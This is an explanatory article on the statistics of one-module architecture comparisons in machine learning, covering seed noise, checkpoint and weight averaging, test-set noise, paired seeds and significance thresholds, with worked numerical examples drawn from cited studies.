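# Comparing neural architectures that differ in one module: fixed backbones, repeated seeds and checkpoint averaging

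## What a one-module comparison measures and why its result is noisy

A module swap is a machine learning experiment that tests one part of a neural network. Researchers replace that part in an existing network, train the old and new versions in the same way, and compare their scores on a task. The part under test is called the module, and the rest of the network is the backbone. The competing networks are variants, and the unmodified one is the baseline. Because training involves chance, the same network trained twice gets two different scores, so a new module can score higher by luck.

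### The module and the backbone

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers, each of which takes in an array of numbers and outputs another. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, first splits its input into tokens (word fragments in a text, short patches in a signal) and represents each token as a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates these lists. Each block has two main layers, a token mixer that combines information across tokens and a feed-forward layer that processes each token separately.

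In the standard Transformer, the token mixer is self-attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's list. It then compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, converts the similarities into shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, write this as Softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the number of entries in each query.

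A module can be swapped because the rest of the block needs only an output of the right shape. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) replaces attention in chosen layers of a trained Transformer with a sequential module that has the same input and output dimensions. *FNet* (2021) had already replaced attention with a Fourier transform, a fixed operation with no learned parameters, and *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021) replaced it with simple pooling and still got competitive results on images.

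The example from here on is an experiment in *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025), a paper on photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical pulse signal that a smartwatch records. The experiment starts from a Transformer with 85 million weights and replaces self-attention in every block with one of seven other mixers: three convolutions, three recurrent networks and a state-space model. Everything else stays the same, and the variants match in size to within about 2%.

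### From a run to a score

A run is one complete training of one variant. The weights start at random values. The program then repeatedly draws a small batch of training examples, measures the network's error on them and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. From time to time it saves the current weights as a checkpoint. After training, the researchers evaluate a checkpoint, usually the last, on a test set of examples held out of training. The result is the score, such as the share of correct answers.

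The recipe is everything about training other than the architecture: the data, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are over time), the batch size and the length of training. The recipe leaves many details to chance, and a program settles these with a pseudo-random number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence.

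### The difference in expected score

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, defines a training configuration as everything training needs except the seed. On that definition a configuration does not determine one model. It determines a whole distribution of models, with a distribution of scores, and Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained networks 100 times per experiment to see what such distributions look like. A module swap therefore aims at a difference between two averages:

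Δ = E[score of variant B] − E[score of variant A]

Here E is the expected value, or average, over all possible seeds, with both variants using the same stated recipe and budget. A matched budget means the variants have the same number of parameters, computation, training data or time. Matching one of these often rules out matching another, so a writer has to say which is matched.

A one-module comparison measures a module's merit only under the training recipe used. When the PPG study trained its networks to fill in hidden stretches of the signal, local convolution beat self-attention on 11 of 16 health-related tasks. With the same data but a contrastive objective, which trains the network to represent two windows of one recording similarly, it won on only 6. The result also depends on the score. Self-attention filled in the hidden signal about as accurately as the alternatives did, but the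 features it learned were less useful on most of the tasks.

Researchers must also choose which sources of variation to average over. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) take the expectation over the seed, fresh draws of the dataset, and the search for good training settings. A researcher who varies only the seed answers the narrower question of which variant is better with the chosen settings and test examples.

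With one run of each variant, the measured gap is Δ plus the random variation in B's score minus the random variation in A's, and a single pair of scores isn't enough to separate them. *Does Transolver really need a Transformer?* (2026) gives an example using Transolver, a network that predicts physical quantities such as the air pressure on a car's surface. One run with attention had an error of 0.0917. With a simpler token mixer in place of attention, the error was 0.0883 under seed 42 and 0.0927 under seed 43, so a comparison using only one of these seeds would have shown either an improvement or a loss, depending on the seed. The attention variant ran only once, so how much its error varies between runs is unknown.

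Single runs are still common because large models are expensive to train. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls independent seeds "uncommon at this scale" and names two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) warns that for models at the lower end of that range, a 2% benchmark gain often reflects only differences in initialisation or data order.

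The remedy is to measure how much the score moves when nothing of interest has changed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compare this to measuring one object twice to learn the ruler's precision. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes before they retrained one configuration with new seeds, and the score moved by more than any of those differences. Variation between runs that differ only in their seed is called seed noise. The standard deviation of the baseline's score across seeds is called the noise floor, and any claimed gain can be compared with it.

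The PPG experiment used three seeds per variant. Each of the 21 runs with one of the seven alternative mixers had a better overall score than all six runs with attention (three with the original version and three with a different position encoding), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, three seeds are too few to rank the best two alternatives, which scored −0.43 and −0.42 (lower is better), with standard deviations across seeds of 0.14 and 0.11.

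### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What varies | Does the training seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random values at the start | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when they come up | Yes |
| Augmentation | Random crops, flips and distortions of training examples | Yes |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network the program switches off at each step | Yes |
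| Hardware non-determinism | The order in which a processor adds up numbers | No |
| Stopping point | The checkpoint that supplies the score | No, apart from some automatic stopping rules |
| Test sample | The examples that happen to be in the test set | No, though a separate seed may draw them |
| Hyperparameter choice | The learning rate and other settings picked before the final run | No, though a random search has its own seed |

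Hardware can make two runs with identical seeds drift apart. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that a graphics processor adds numbers in many parallel threads, whose order changes from one run to the next. Special software settings remove this effect but slow training. In the paper's tests, the slowdown ranged from small to several times the normal training time.

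Training can amplify a change as small as a rounding error. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed. The two runs differed only in one initial weight, which was changed by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, their accuracies were more than ten percentage points apart. They ended close together, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but over many repetitions this tiny change produced roughly as much variation in final accuracy as a new set of initial weights. So the noise from different sources does not simply add up, and fixing one source while the others vary does little to reduce the variation.

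Two papers that each used five seeds may also have varied different sources of randomness. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a noise floor from five seeds for the initial weights, with the data seed held constant. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, separate a "model seed", which governs initial weights, shuffling and dropout, from a "data seed", which splits the dataset into training and test parts. In their experiments the data seed usually mattered more. A spread over seeds is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says what the seeds controlled.

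Giving both variants the same seed doesn't make their training runs follow the same path either. A new module often needs a different number of random starting values, so unless the code seeds each layer separately, every layer initialized after it also gets different values. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, finds that shared seeds reduce noise when the outcomes under the two alternatives tend to rise and fall together. A module swap may not meet this condition, so it needs to be checked.

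The stopping point adds a different kind of variation. Near the end of a run, the score still changes from one checkpoint to the next, so the score at the planned last step isn't necessarily typical. This variation is called checkpoint noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that one billion-parameter language model's accuracy on a science quiz spanned a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints.

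The test set also adds noise, because it is only a sample of the cases that the network might meet. Jordan shows how this noise mixes with seed noise. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times, split the test images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. After full-length training, they hardly did. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. The high-scoring networks happened to suit particular test images and were not better classifiers. Jordan found exceptions, including unstable training, where some runs really are worse than others.

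Hyperparameters, the settings not learned during training, add more random variation because a search tries only some of the possible values. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated whole searches while holding the other sources of variation fixed. On average, the results varied about as much as they did when the initial weights changed.

### Averaging scores and averaging weights

Researchers combine late checkpoints in two ways, whose names are easy to confuse. In score averaging, they evaluate each of the last few checkpoints separately and take the mean of the scores, leaving the models unchanged. The mean is a steadier estimate of the run's performance near its end than a single checkpoint's score. Heineman and colleagues recommend score averaging but add that it reduces only one of many sources of noise. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, so averaging their scores doesn't reduce the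 variation between seeds.

Weight averaging creates a new network from the mean of several checkpoints' weights, and that network needs its own evaluation. Its score can be higher or lower than the mean of the checkpoints' scores, because a network's score is not a linear function of its weights. Developers use weight averaging to get a better model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made by merging the last six checkpoints, and its developers found the merged model stronger than any of the six. The base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is also a merge. Merging does not always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merges, and none was better across the board than the best single checkpoint.

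In a module swap, weight averaging is part of the training recipe, so it must be applied to both variants or to neither. If the averaged weights of the new variant are compared with a single checkpoint of the baseline, the difference reflects both the new module and the averaging.

### Noise and unfairness

The chance effects described so far raise the score in some repetitions and lower it in others, so they average out over enough repetitions of the right kind. Running more seeds reduces seed noise, and using more test examples reduces the noise from sampling the test set. An unfair comparison shifts the result in the same direction every time, so more runs don't remove the bias.

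*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compares two variants of an agent that has 32 steps to pick up a red ball in a small grid world and sees only the few squares in front of it. One variant had an LSTM, a recurrent module that carries information from step to step, and the other had no memory. The LSTM variant succeeded 25 percentage points more often. Reveron-Fonseca trained both with 30 seeds and calculated that about ten would be enough to detect a 10-point gap, so chance did not explain the difference. The result suggested that memory helps.

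But the LSTM could also count steps. This is useful because episodes end at a fixed limit and the reward shrinks with time, and the variant without memory had no way to track the step. Reveron-Fonseca built a third variant, a memory-free network of the LSTM's size with the step number as an extra input. On new maps it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM. The extra size without the step number brought no measurable benefit. The 25-point difference between the first two networks was real under that recipe, but the third variant showed that memory was not the main reason for it. Running more seeds of the first two would only have made the wrong explanation look more certain.

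Most unfairness in module swaps has more ordinary causes, such as a larger network on one side or a learning rate that suits only one variant. In the same study, the memory-free network did best at a rate of 0.001, while a variant that saw its last four observations needed 0.0003, so a single shared rate would have handicapped one of them. Selective reporting also makes a comparison unfair. Jordan's classifier averaged 94.42%, but some seeds took it above 95%, so reporting the best of many runs for a new module and an ordinary run for the baseline can produce a half-point gain even if the module makes no difference. Using the peak checkpoint, the one with the highest measured score, on only one side has a similar effect.

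Tuning can add either noise or bias to the comparison. If both variants get the same search effort, chance differences in what the search finds are noise, and repeating the search averages them out. If researchers tune the new module for weeks but copy the baseline's settings from an old paper, the unequal effort biases the comparison, and repeating the runs with those settings doesn't remove the bias.

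## How averaging over seeds and checkpoints reduces error

Averaging over seeds and averaging over checkpoints both make a comparison less noisy, but they reduce different kinds of noise. Each extra seed requires a new training run, while each extra checkpoint requires only another evaluation of an existing run. Training a few seeds and averaging many checkpoints from each therefore takes less compute than training many seeds, and a simple statistical model shows how much this can reduce error.

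### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose a researcher trains S runs of one variant, each with its own seed, and evaluates k late checkpoints of each run. The model treats every measured score as a sum:

score = μ + a + e

Here μ is the variant's expected score. The seed effect a is how far one run's late scores, as a group, lie above or below μ. The checkpoint effect e is how far a single checkpoint's score lies from its run's level. The model assumes that scores have stopped climbing, so a run's late checkpoints differ only by chance.

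The variance of an effect is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. The variances of independent effects add, so if the seed and checkpoint effects are independent and have variances v and w, a single score has variance v + w.

Now average the k checkpoints of one run. They all have the same seed effect, so it stays in the average at full size. The checkpoint effects partly cancel, and if they are independent, the variance of their average is w/k. But neighbouring checkpoints tend to resemble each other, because training changes the weights only a little between them. Let r be the correlation between the checkpoint effects of one run, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their sum then consists of k variances of size w and k(k − 1) covariances of size rw. Dividing by k² gives w(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.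 Runs with different seeds are independent, so averaging over S of them divides everything by S:

variance of the mean = v/S + w(1 + (k − 1)r)/(S·k)

The number of checkpoints appears only in the term with w, so evaluating more checkpoints does not change v/S, and only more seeds reduce it. Bouthillier and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for runs that are correlated because they share one hyperparameter search.

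If scores have an SD of 0.5 points across seeds and 0.8 points across checkpoints within a run, the mean of three runs with one checkpoint each has a standard error of √((0.25 + 0.64)/3), or 0.54 points. Averaging ten independent checkpoints per run reduces the standard error to 0.32, but if the checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.45. With three seeds, checkpoint averaging cannot reduce it below 0.5/√3, or 0.29, because the seed noise remains.

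When checkpoints are correlated, adding more soon does little to reduce error. At r = 0.5, ten checkpoints reduce error about as much as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them reduces it more than two independent ones would. Six seeds with one checkpoint each give an error of 0.39 points, which is better than three seeds with ten checkpoints correlated at 0.5 but worse than three seeds with ten independent checkpoints. The calculation also requires the researcher to choose the checkpoints in advance, since picking each run's peak checkpoint biases the score upward.

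It is hard to estimate v and w separately. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) estimates checkpoint variance by computing the variance among each run's checkpoints and then averaging over runs. This is unbiased when the checkpoints are independent draws. If every pair of checkpoints in a run has correlation r, the estimate is w(1 − r) on average, because the variance within a run leaves out whatever its checkpoints have in common. That shared part looks like a seed effect, so you can't tell from the scores alone whether a run had a lucky seed or a lucky final stretch of training.

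Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of the mean without this split by averaging the checkpoints within each run and using the spread of the S resulting averages. It is a mistake to treat all S·k scores as separate observations. In the example with ten independent checkpoints, treating the thirty scores this way would give an uncertainty of about 0.16 points, half the true value of 0.32.

### What an error bar can mean

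The SD across runs describes how much single runs vary, and it does not shrink systematically as researchers add runs. The standard error describes how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. It equals the SD divided by √S, and the figures of 0.54, 0.32 and 0.45 above are standard errors. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With only a few runs, it extends t standard errors to each side of the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the SD being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

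The standard deviation (SD), standard error and 95% confidence interval give very different error bars for the same data. With three runs and one checkpoint each, the example has an SD of 0.94 points, a standard error of 0.54 and a 95% interval of ±2.3 points. A table entry such as "71.2 ± 0.5" is therefore ambiguous. If 0.5 is a standard error from three runs, the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points. If 0.5 is the half-width of that interval, the SD across runs is only about 0.2 points.

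An error bar also needs a label saying what varied. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, reports SDs below 0.5 points across three seeds on all five tasks measured, and warns against treating them as confidence intervals. The test questions stay the same across seeds, so the SDs exclude uncertainty from the choice of questions, which the paper considers larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the opposite ranking, with variation between training runs about twice as large as the error bar papers usually quote. The two results are compatible because the *VANTAGE-Bench* seeds repeat the evaluation of one finished model that always picks its most likely answer, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their model for every seed.

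*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of sentence representations for ancient languages, reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately. One table gives intervals over test sentences for a single run of each model, and another gives the SD over three training seeds for the leading model. That model found the right passage first about 13 percentage points more often than the next best, and its interval over test sentences, 58% to 63%, did not overlap with any other model's. The paper adds that overlapping intervals would not have shown two models to be equal. Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when a test of the difference is significant.

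Papers define "seed noise" in more than one way. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) computes the SD across ten training runs at each of 21 points in training, then averages the 21 SDs. Heineman and colleagues first average the scores of each run's last checkpoints, then compute the SD across runs. In the model above, the first method's SD includes all the checkpoint noise, while the second method removes part of it by averaging first. With ten independent checkpoints, the two methods would give about 0.94 and 0.56 points for the same networks in the example.

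### The smallest difference a t-test can detect

A t-test divides the difference between two variants' means by the standard error of that difference. Because the variances add, this standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or √2 times the standard error of one mean when the two means have equal standard errors. An appendix of the paper by Bouthillier and colleagues adds the two standard deviations instead, which overstates the noise, but the main text uses the correct formula.

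With three runs of each variant, the estimate of the spread has four degrees of freedom (six results minus two fitted means), so the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level is 2.78. In the example, the difference must reach 2.78 × √2 × 0.54, or about 2.1 points, to be significant with one checkpoint per run, and about 1.3 points with ten independent checkpoints. These figures assume that the measured spread equals the true spread.

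| Checkpoints per run | 3 seeds per variant | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10, independent | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No checkpoint noise (the limit) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Using more seeds lowers both the standard error and the critical value. With one checkpoint per seed, going from three seeds to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference by more than half.

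The table gives the size a measured difference must reach to be statistically significant. With three seeds and one checkpoint, an experiment will miss a true improvement of exactly 2.1 points about half the time, because the measured difference will fall below the threshold. The true difference has to be about 2.9 points for 80% of such experiments to detect it. A nonsignificant result from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a module makes no difference. The 5% error rate applies only to a single planned comparison, so a researcher who tests many modules needs to correct for multiple comparisons. If the new module makes training less stable, Welch's t-test is safer because it does not assume equal variances.

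Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging a new method by the probability that one of its runs beats a run of the old method. They suggest requiring a probability of at least 75%, along with evidence that it is above 50%. If both variants have normally distributed scores with the same SD, 75% corresponds to a difference of about 0.95 SDs, or 0.9 points in the example with one checkpoint. By their calculation, reliably detecting an advantage of this size takes 29 runs of each method.

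Their simulations also show the danger of judging single runs by a fixed threshold. The threshold was about two SDs, the typical size of published improvements. Comparing one run of each method produced false positives in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold brought false positives below 5% but missed about 90% of the improvements, since many were smaller than two SDs. A t-test avoids this problem because its threshold falls as the number of runs grows.

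### How uncertain a noise floor is

A few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise floor. If scores follow a normal distribution, (n − 1) times the sample variance, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three seeds, the 95% interval for the true SD runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the sample SD. Three baseline runs with an SD of 0.2 points are therefore compatible with a true noise floor between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

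The upper end is so high because three runs can easily give similar results by chance, so a paper that reports a very small noise floor from three runs may have underestimated it. The interval narrows to 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate with five seeds, 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten, and 0.80 to 1.3 times with thirty.

Heineman and colleagues examined the same problem for checkpoint noise. They treated the SD of scores across the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter language model as the true value, then estimated it from random subsets. On ARC Challenge, a science quiz, the estimate from five checkpoints was within 20% of the full value in 44% of draws. With ten checkpoints this rose to 70%, and with twenty to 98%. The 98% overstates how reliable twenty checkpoints are, because they make up two-thirds of the set they are compared with. The chi-squared formula for independent, normally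 distributed scores predicts 42% for five checkpoints, close to the measured 44%, and 29% for three.

Readers can also misuse a noise floor that is known exactly, because it describes the spread of single runs, and the difference between two runs has an SD √2 times as large. Two runs of the same network differ by more than one noise floor about 48% of the time, and by more than two about 16% of the time. When both variants have three runs and the same spread, their means must differ by about 2.3 noise floors to be significant in a t-test at the 5% level. With ten runs each, 0.94 is enough. These thresholds allow for the uncertainty in the estimated SD, but dividing a gain by the noise floor and comparing the result with 1.96 does not.

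Results on individual test questions can sometimes give a more precise estimate of noise than overall scores do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five evaluations of a model on 100 questions, with a coin flip for each answer. Estimating the noise separately for each question had about 500 times less variance than estimating it from the five overall scores. This works when chance affects each question independently. Wang notes that this is true of random variation in a model's answers but not of training seeds, which can make a whole model better or worse.

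### When pairing runs by seed helps

Instead of comparing two separate groups of runs, a researcher can give each seed to both variants and analyse the differences within pairs. If both variants have variance σ² and their scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the variance of one paired difference is:

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the correlation is high, a seed that is good for one variant is also good for the other, so its effect cancels when the scores are subtracted. The variance of the difference is the same as for unpaired runs if the correlation is zero, and larger if it is negative.

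*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* compared learned government policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the training goal and the outcome measured. In one setting, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero.

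The paper concludes that pairing loses nothing when the correlation is zero. This is true of the variance but not of the t-test. Three pairs provide only three differences and two degrees of freedom, so the critical value rises from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing then gives a lower threshold only if:

4.30 × √(1 − ρ) < 2.78

With three pairs, pairing narrows the 95% confidence interval only if the correlation between paired results is above about 0.58. This break-even correlation falls to about 0.31 with five pairs and about 0.14 with ten. The 22 pairs in the economic simulation were easily enough, but many module swaps have only three.

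The scores of two architectures probably do not correlate that strongly. The paper attributes its high correlations to the seed steering learning towards one of a few types of tax policy, which basic income then changes only slightly. Neural network training is often more sensitive to small changes. Jordan confirmed Summers and Dinneen's finding that a tiny change to one initial weight can produce the usual variation between runs, although he found that the result depends on the length of training. Replacing a module is a much larger change, so it would be surprising if the same seeds regularly favoured both architectures when the networks are trained from scratch.

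Some experiments have a stronger basis for pairing. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds. They then trained each copy further on text with swapped gendered pronouns and measured how closely its gender associations for occupations matched real employment statistics. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the extra training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlap, but most individual copies improved, and the paired analysis found an average reduction of 0.162 with a p-value of 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.)

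Each pair in that experiment started from the same trained network. A module swap is paired in the same way if researchers replace a layer in an already trained network. When two architectures must be trained separately from scratch, Sellam and colleagues recommend an unpaired analysis, which assumes zero correlation. This is cautious unless the true correlation is negative.

A small experiment can't estimate the correlation between paired scores precisely enough to show whether a paired or unpaired test is better. Even with ten pairs, an observed correlation of 0.58 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.89. Researchers should therefore choose the test before they see the scores, because running both and reporting the more favourable result raises the rate of false positives.

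### The same seed with different random draws

Replacing a module can change the random numbers used to initialize the rest of the backbone, even when both variants have the same seed. If the baseline's attention layer uses the first million random numbers and its replacement uses only 600,000, the next layer starts 400,000 places earlier in the sequence and gets different initial weights. If the program uses the same generator to shuffle the training data, the order of the examples changes too.

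*Twin training*, an undated blog post on comparing models, points out that one extra call to a shared random number generator changes every number drawn after it, and that data loading, augmentation and dropout may all use such a generator. The post recommends training the models side by side in one program that loads and augments each batch once, then trains every model on it. The models see the same data in the same order, however many random numbers their own layers use.

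The post shows three models' training curves rising and falling together, which suggests that most of the visible jumps come from the batches. The curves agree partly because the program also measures the models on the same batches, some of which are harder than others. This agreement does not establish that the final scores would correlate across seeds. Twin training also can't give modules with different shapes the same initial weights, although a researcher can copy the backbone's initial weights from one variant to the other.

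Separate random number generators achieve much the same with ordinary runs. Bouthillier and colleagues seeded data splitting, data order and augmentation separately. Their version of the software had a single generator for the models, so they seeded it once before creating the initial weights and again before dropout. The second seeding prevents the number of random values used for a module's initial weights from affecting later draws. They consider matching the initial weights of different architectures of little use but harmless, and they advise pairing in case of doubt. That advice is reasonable for running the experiment, but with three runs, a paired t-test has a higher critical value than an unpaired one and so loses power unless the paired results are highly correlated.

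### The test set that all runs share

The model so far omits item noise, which comes from sampling the test set. This noise remains however many runs are averaged, because every run is tested on the same questions.

A binomial formula approximates the noise in a single accuracy score. If the true accuracy is p and the test has N independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). At an accuracy of 80%, this is 1.3 points for 1,000 questions and 0.4 points for 10,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the variation they measured by resampling the data in three classification tasks.

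Scores on very small tests are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models repeatedly on a 30-question mathematics test, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. At 30% accuracy, the binomial standard error is 8.4 points.

A module swap doesn't need the item noise of each score, only that of the difference. Let pA(x) and pB(x) be the average scores of the two variants on question x over all possible runs. Item noise then contributes this variance to the difference:

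Var[pB(x) − pA(x)]/N = (Var[pA(x)] + Var[pB(x)] − 2Cov[pA(x), pB(x)])/N

Questions that are hard for one variant are usually hard for the other, so the covariance between their scores is positive and much of the noise cancels in the difference. Suppose two trained networks answer 700 and 715 of 1,000 questions correctly. If they had taken separate tests of 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points. If they took the same test, and 40 questions were answered correctly by only the second network and 25 by only the first, the standard error is about 0.8 points, because the other 935 questions don't distinguish between the networks. The gap of 1.5 points is still not significant.

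Neither S nor k appears in the formula for item noise, so averaging checkpoints can't reduce it. Wang similarly notes that two training curves may stay apart for thousands of steps, but the gap could still reflect the choice of questions because every point comes from the same ones.

Averaging still helps when item noise is small relative to the rest of the noise. Wang compared two training runs of a coding model, both started from the same checkpoint, on 500 software problems. Resampling the problems separately for each model did not show a meaningful difference. Comparing the models problem by problem gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Item noise was about a sixth of the noise in the models' answers. Averaging does not reduce item noise, so it could not lower the standard error below about a sixth of its original value.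 The analysis used one run per method, so it is stronger evidence that the two models differ than that the methods do.

Test set size also affects how much seeds appear to matter. The accuracy of Jordan's fully trained image classifiers had an SD of 0.149 points across seeds on 10,000 test images. He predicted an SD of 0.145 points if each image had its own fixed error rate and each network's errors were independent across images. From the small remainder, he estimated that accuracy on all possible images of this kind varied between seeds by only 0.033 points. A larger test set would therefore remove most of this seed noise.

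This does not hold for every network. After only four passes through the data, the SD was 0.56 points on the test images and an estimated 0.52 on all possible images, so some networks really were better than others. Short training alone doesn't explain this, because in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), networks trained for at most 20 passes had at least five times less variance on all possible images than on the test set. The paper attributes this to how quickly training converges. Fine-tuning a large version of BERT was unstable in Jordan's tests, with SDs of 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 on all possible examples. For such a network, more test examples would barely reduce seed noise, and only more runs would help.

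A conclusion about how a training method performs on new examples has to account for variation in both the seeds and the test examples. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, randomly draws seeds and test examples from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference in performance. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference could vary. For two separately trained architectures, the method draws seeds independently for each but uses the same test examples for both, so noise from the examples can still cancel.

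One study compared copies of BERT that had extra training on text with swapped pronouns to 25 new models trained on such text from the start. The new models' gender associations were less closely correlated with employment statistics, by 0.064 on average. The p-value was 0.005 when only the seeds were resampled, 0.053 when only the test's 60 occupations were resampled, and 0.132 when both were. Resampling only the seeds would therefore have suggested a clear improvement, although the test contained too few occupations to support that conclusion.

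## Repeated training runs: how much the seed changes a score

When training runs differ only in their seed, scores on standard image benchmarks have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. The standard deviation can exceed two points when training is unstable, such as when fine-tuning a large version of BERT on a small dataset. Part of this variation comes from real differences in quality between the trained networks, and only more seeds can average it out. The rest arises because equally good networks get different test examples right, and either more seeds or a larger test set can reduce it.

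### Which source of noise is largest

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation in a score. They used five tasks: classifying small images, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained the network 200 times, changing that source's seed each time and keeping the other seeds fixed.

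Resampling the data changed the scores more than any other source of variation. Each training set was drawn at random from all available examples, with repeats allowed, and the test examples came from those left over. New initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and a new order of training examples produced about as much as new initial weights. Half the variance still means a standard deviation about 70% as large, so neither effect is negligible.

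These proportions do not carry over directly to a module swap. The resampling changed the test set as well as the training set, and noise from the test set partly cancels when two variants are scored on the same test set. In the two language tasks, every run started from the same pretrained BERT model, and the initialisation seed affected only the final classification layer. The experiment therefore can't show how much initial weights matter when researchers train a whole language model from scratch.

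### Why a hundred runs can share one error

Researchers often tune a variant once and then train it several times with the chosen settings, changing only the initial weights. If the chosen learning rate happens to suit the particular data split that all the runs use, they share an error that averaging does not remove. As with correlated checkpoints, adding more runs soon stops helping. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, a hundred runs are about as informative as two independent ones.

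Bouthillier and colleagues compared this practice with an ideal procedure that repeats the whole search before every run. When they changed only the initial weights, the mean of up to 100 runs was at best about as accurate as the mean of two ideal runs. Changing the data split helped more, with or without new weights. With new splits alone, accuracy levelled off at the equivalent of 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task. When they changed everything except the tuned settings, it reached the equivalent of 2 to 100. The extra randomness can make individual scores vary more, but it brings their mean closer to the true value because the runs no longer share the same lucky or unlucky choices.

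The ideal procedure took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, and the version with a single search took 21 hours. The 51-fold saving reported in the paper comes from tuning only once. Randomising more of the remaining steps adds no compute and recovers some of the accuracy lost by not repeating the search.

In a module swap, an error that recurs across runs distorts the comparison more when it affects only one variant. An easy data split raises both scores, so most of its effect cancels when the scores are compared. A lucky search for the new module raises only that module's score, and running more seeds afterwards doesn't remove the advantage.

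### Counting how often one variant wins

The probability-of-outperforming rule of Bouthillier and colleagues compares two variants by the share of paired runs in which the new variant scores higher, rather than by the difference in mean scores. Researchers resample the pairs many times to get a confidence interval for this share. They accept the new variant if the lower end of the interval is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%.

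In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule had a false-positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements, far fewer than a fixed threshold on the average difference did. The rule still worked reasonably well when the simulated runs shared one hyperparameter search, although its error rates became less reliable.

The 75% requirement applies to the upper end of the interval, so a module can pass even when its estimated win rate is below 75%. If the new module wins 20 of 29 pairs, or 69%, the interval runs from about 52% to 86% and the module passes. This result makes a meaningful improvement plausible but does not establish one.

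The rule is also unreliable with very few runs. If a new module wins all three pairs, every resample contains only wins, so both ends of the interval are 100%, even though two equally good variants would produce this result one time in eight. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this type of interval only for probabilities below 95%. Lowering the threshold also increases the number of runs needed per method, from 29 at 75% to about 180 at 60% and more than 700 at 55%. With three to five seeds, a t-test is more practical.

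### Thousands of seeds, and changing ranks

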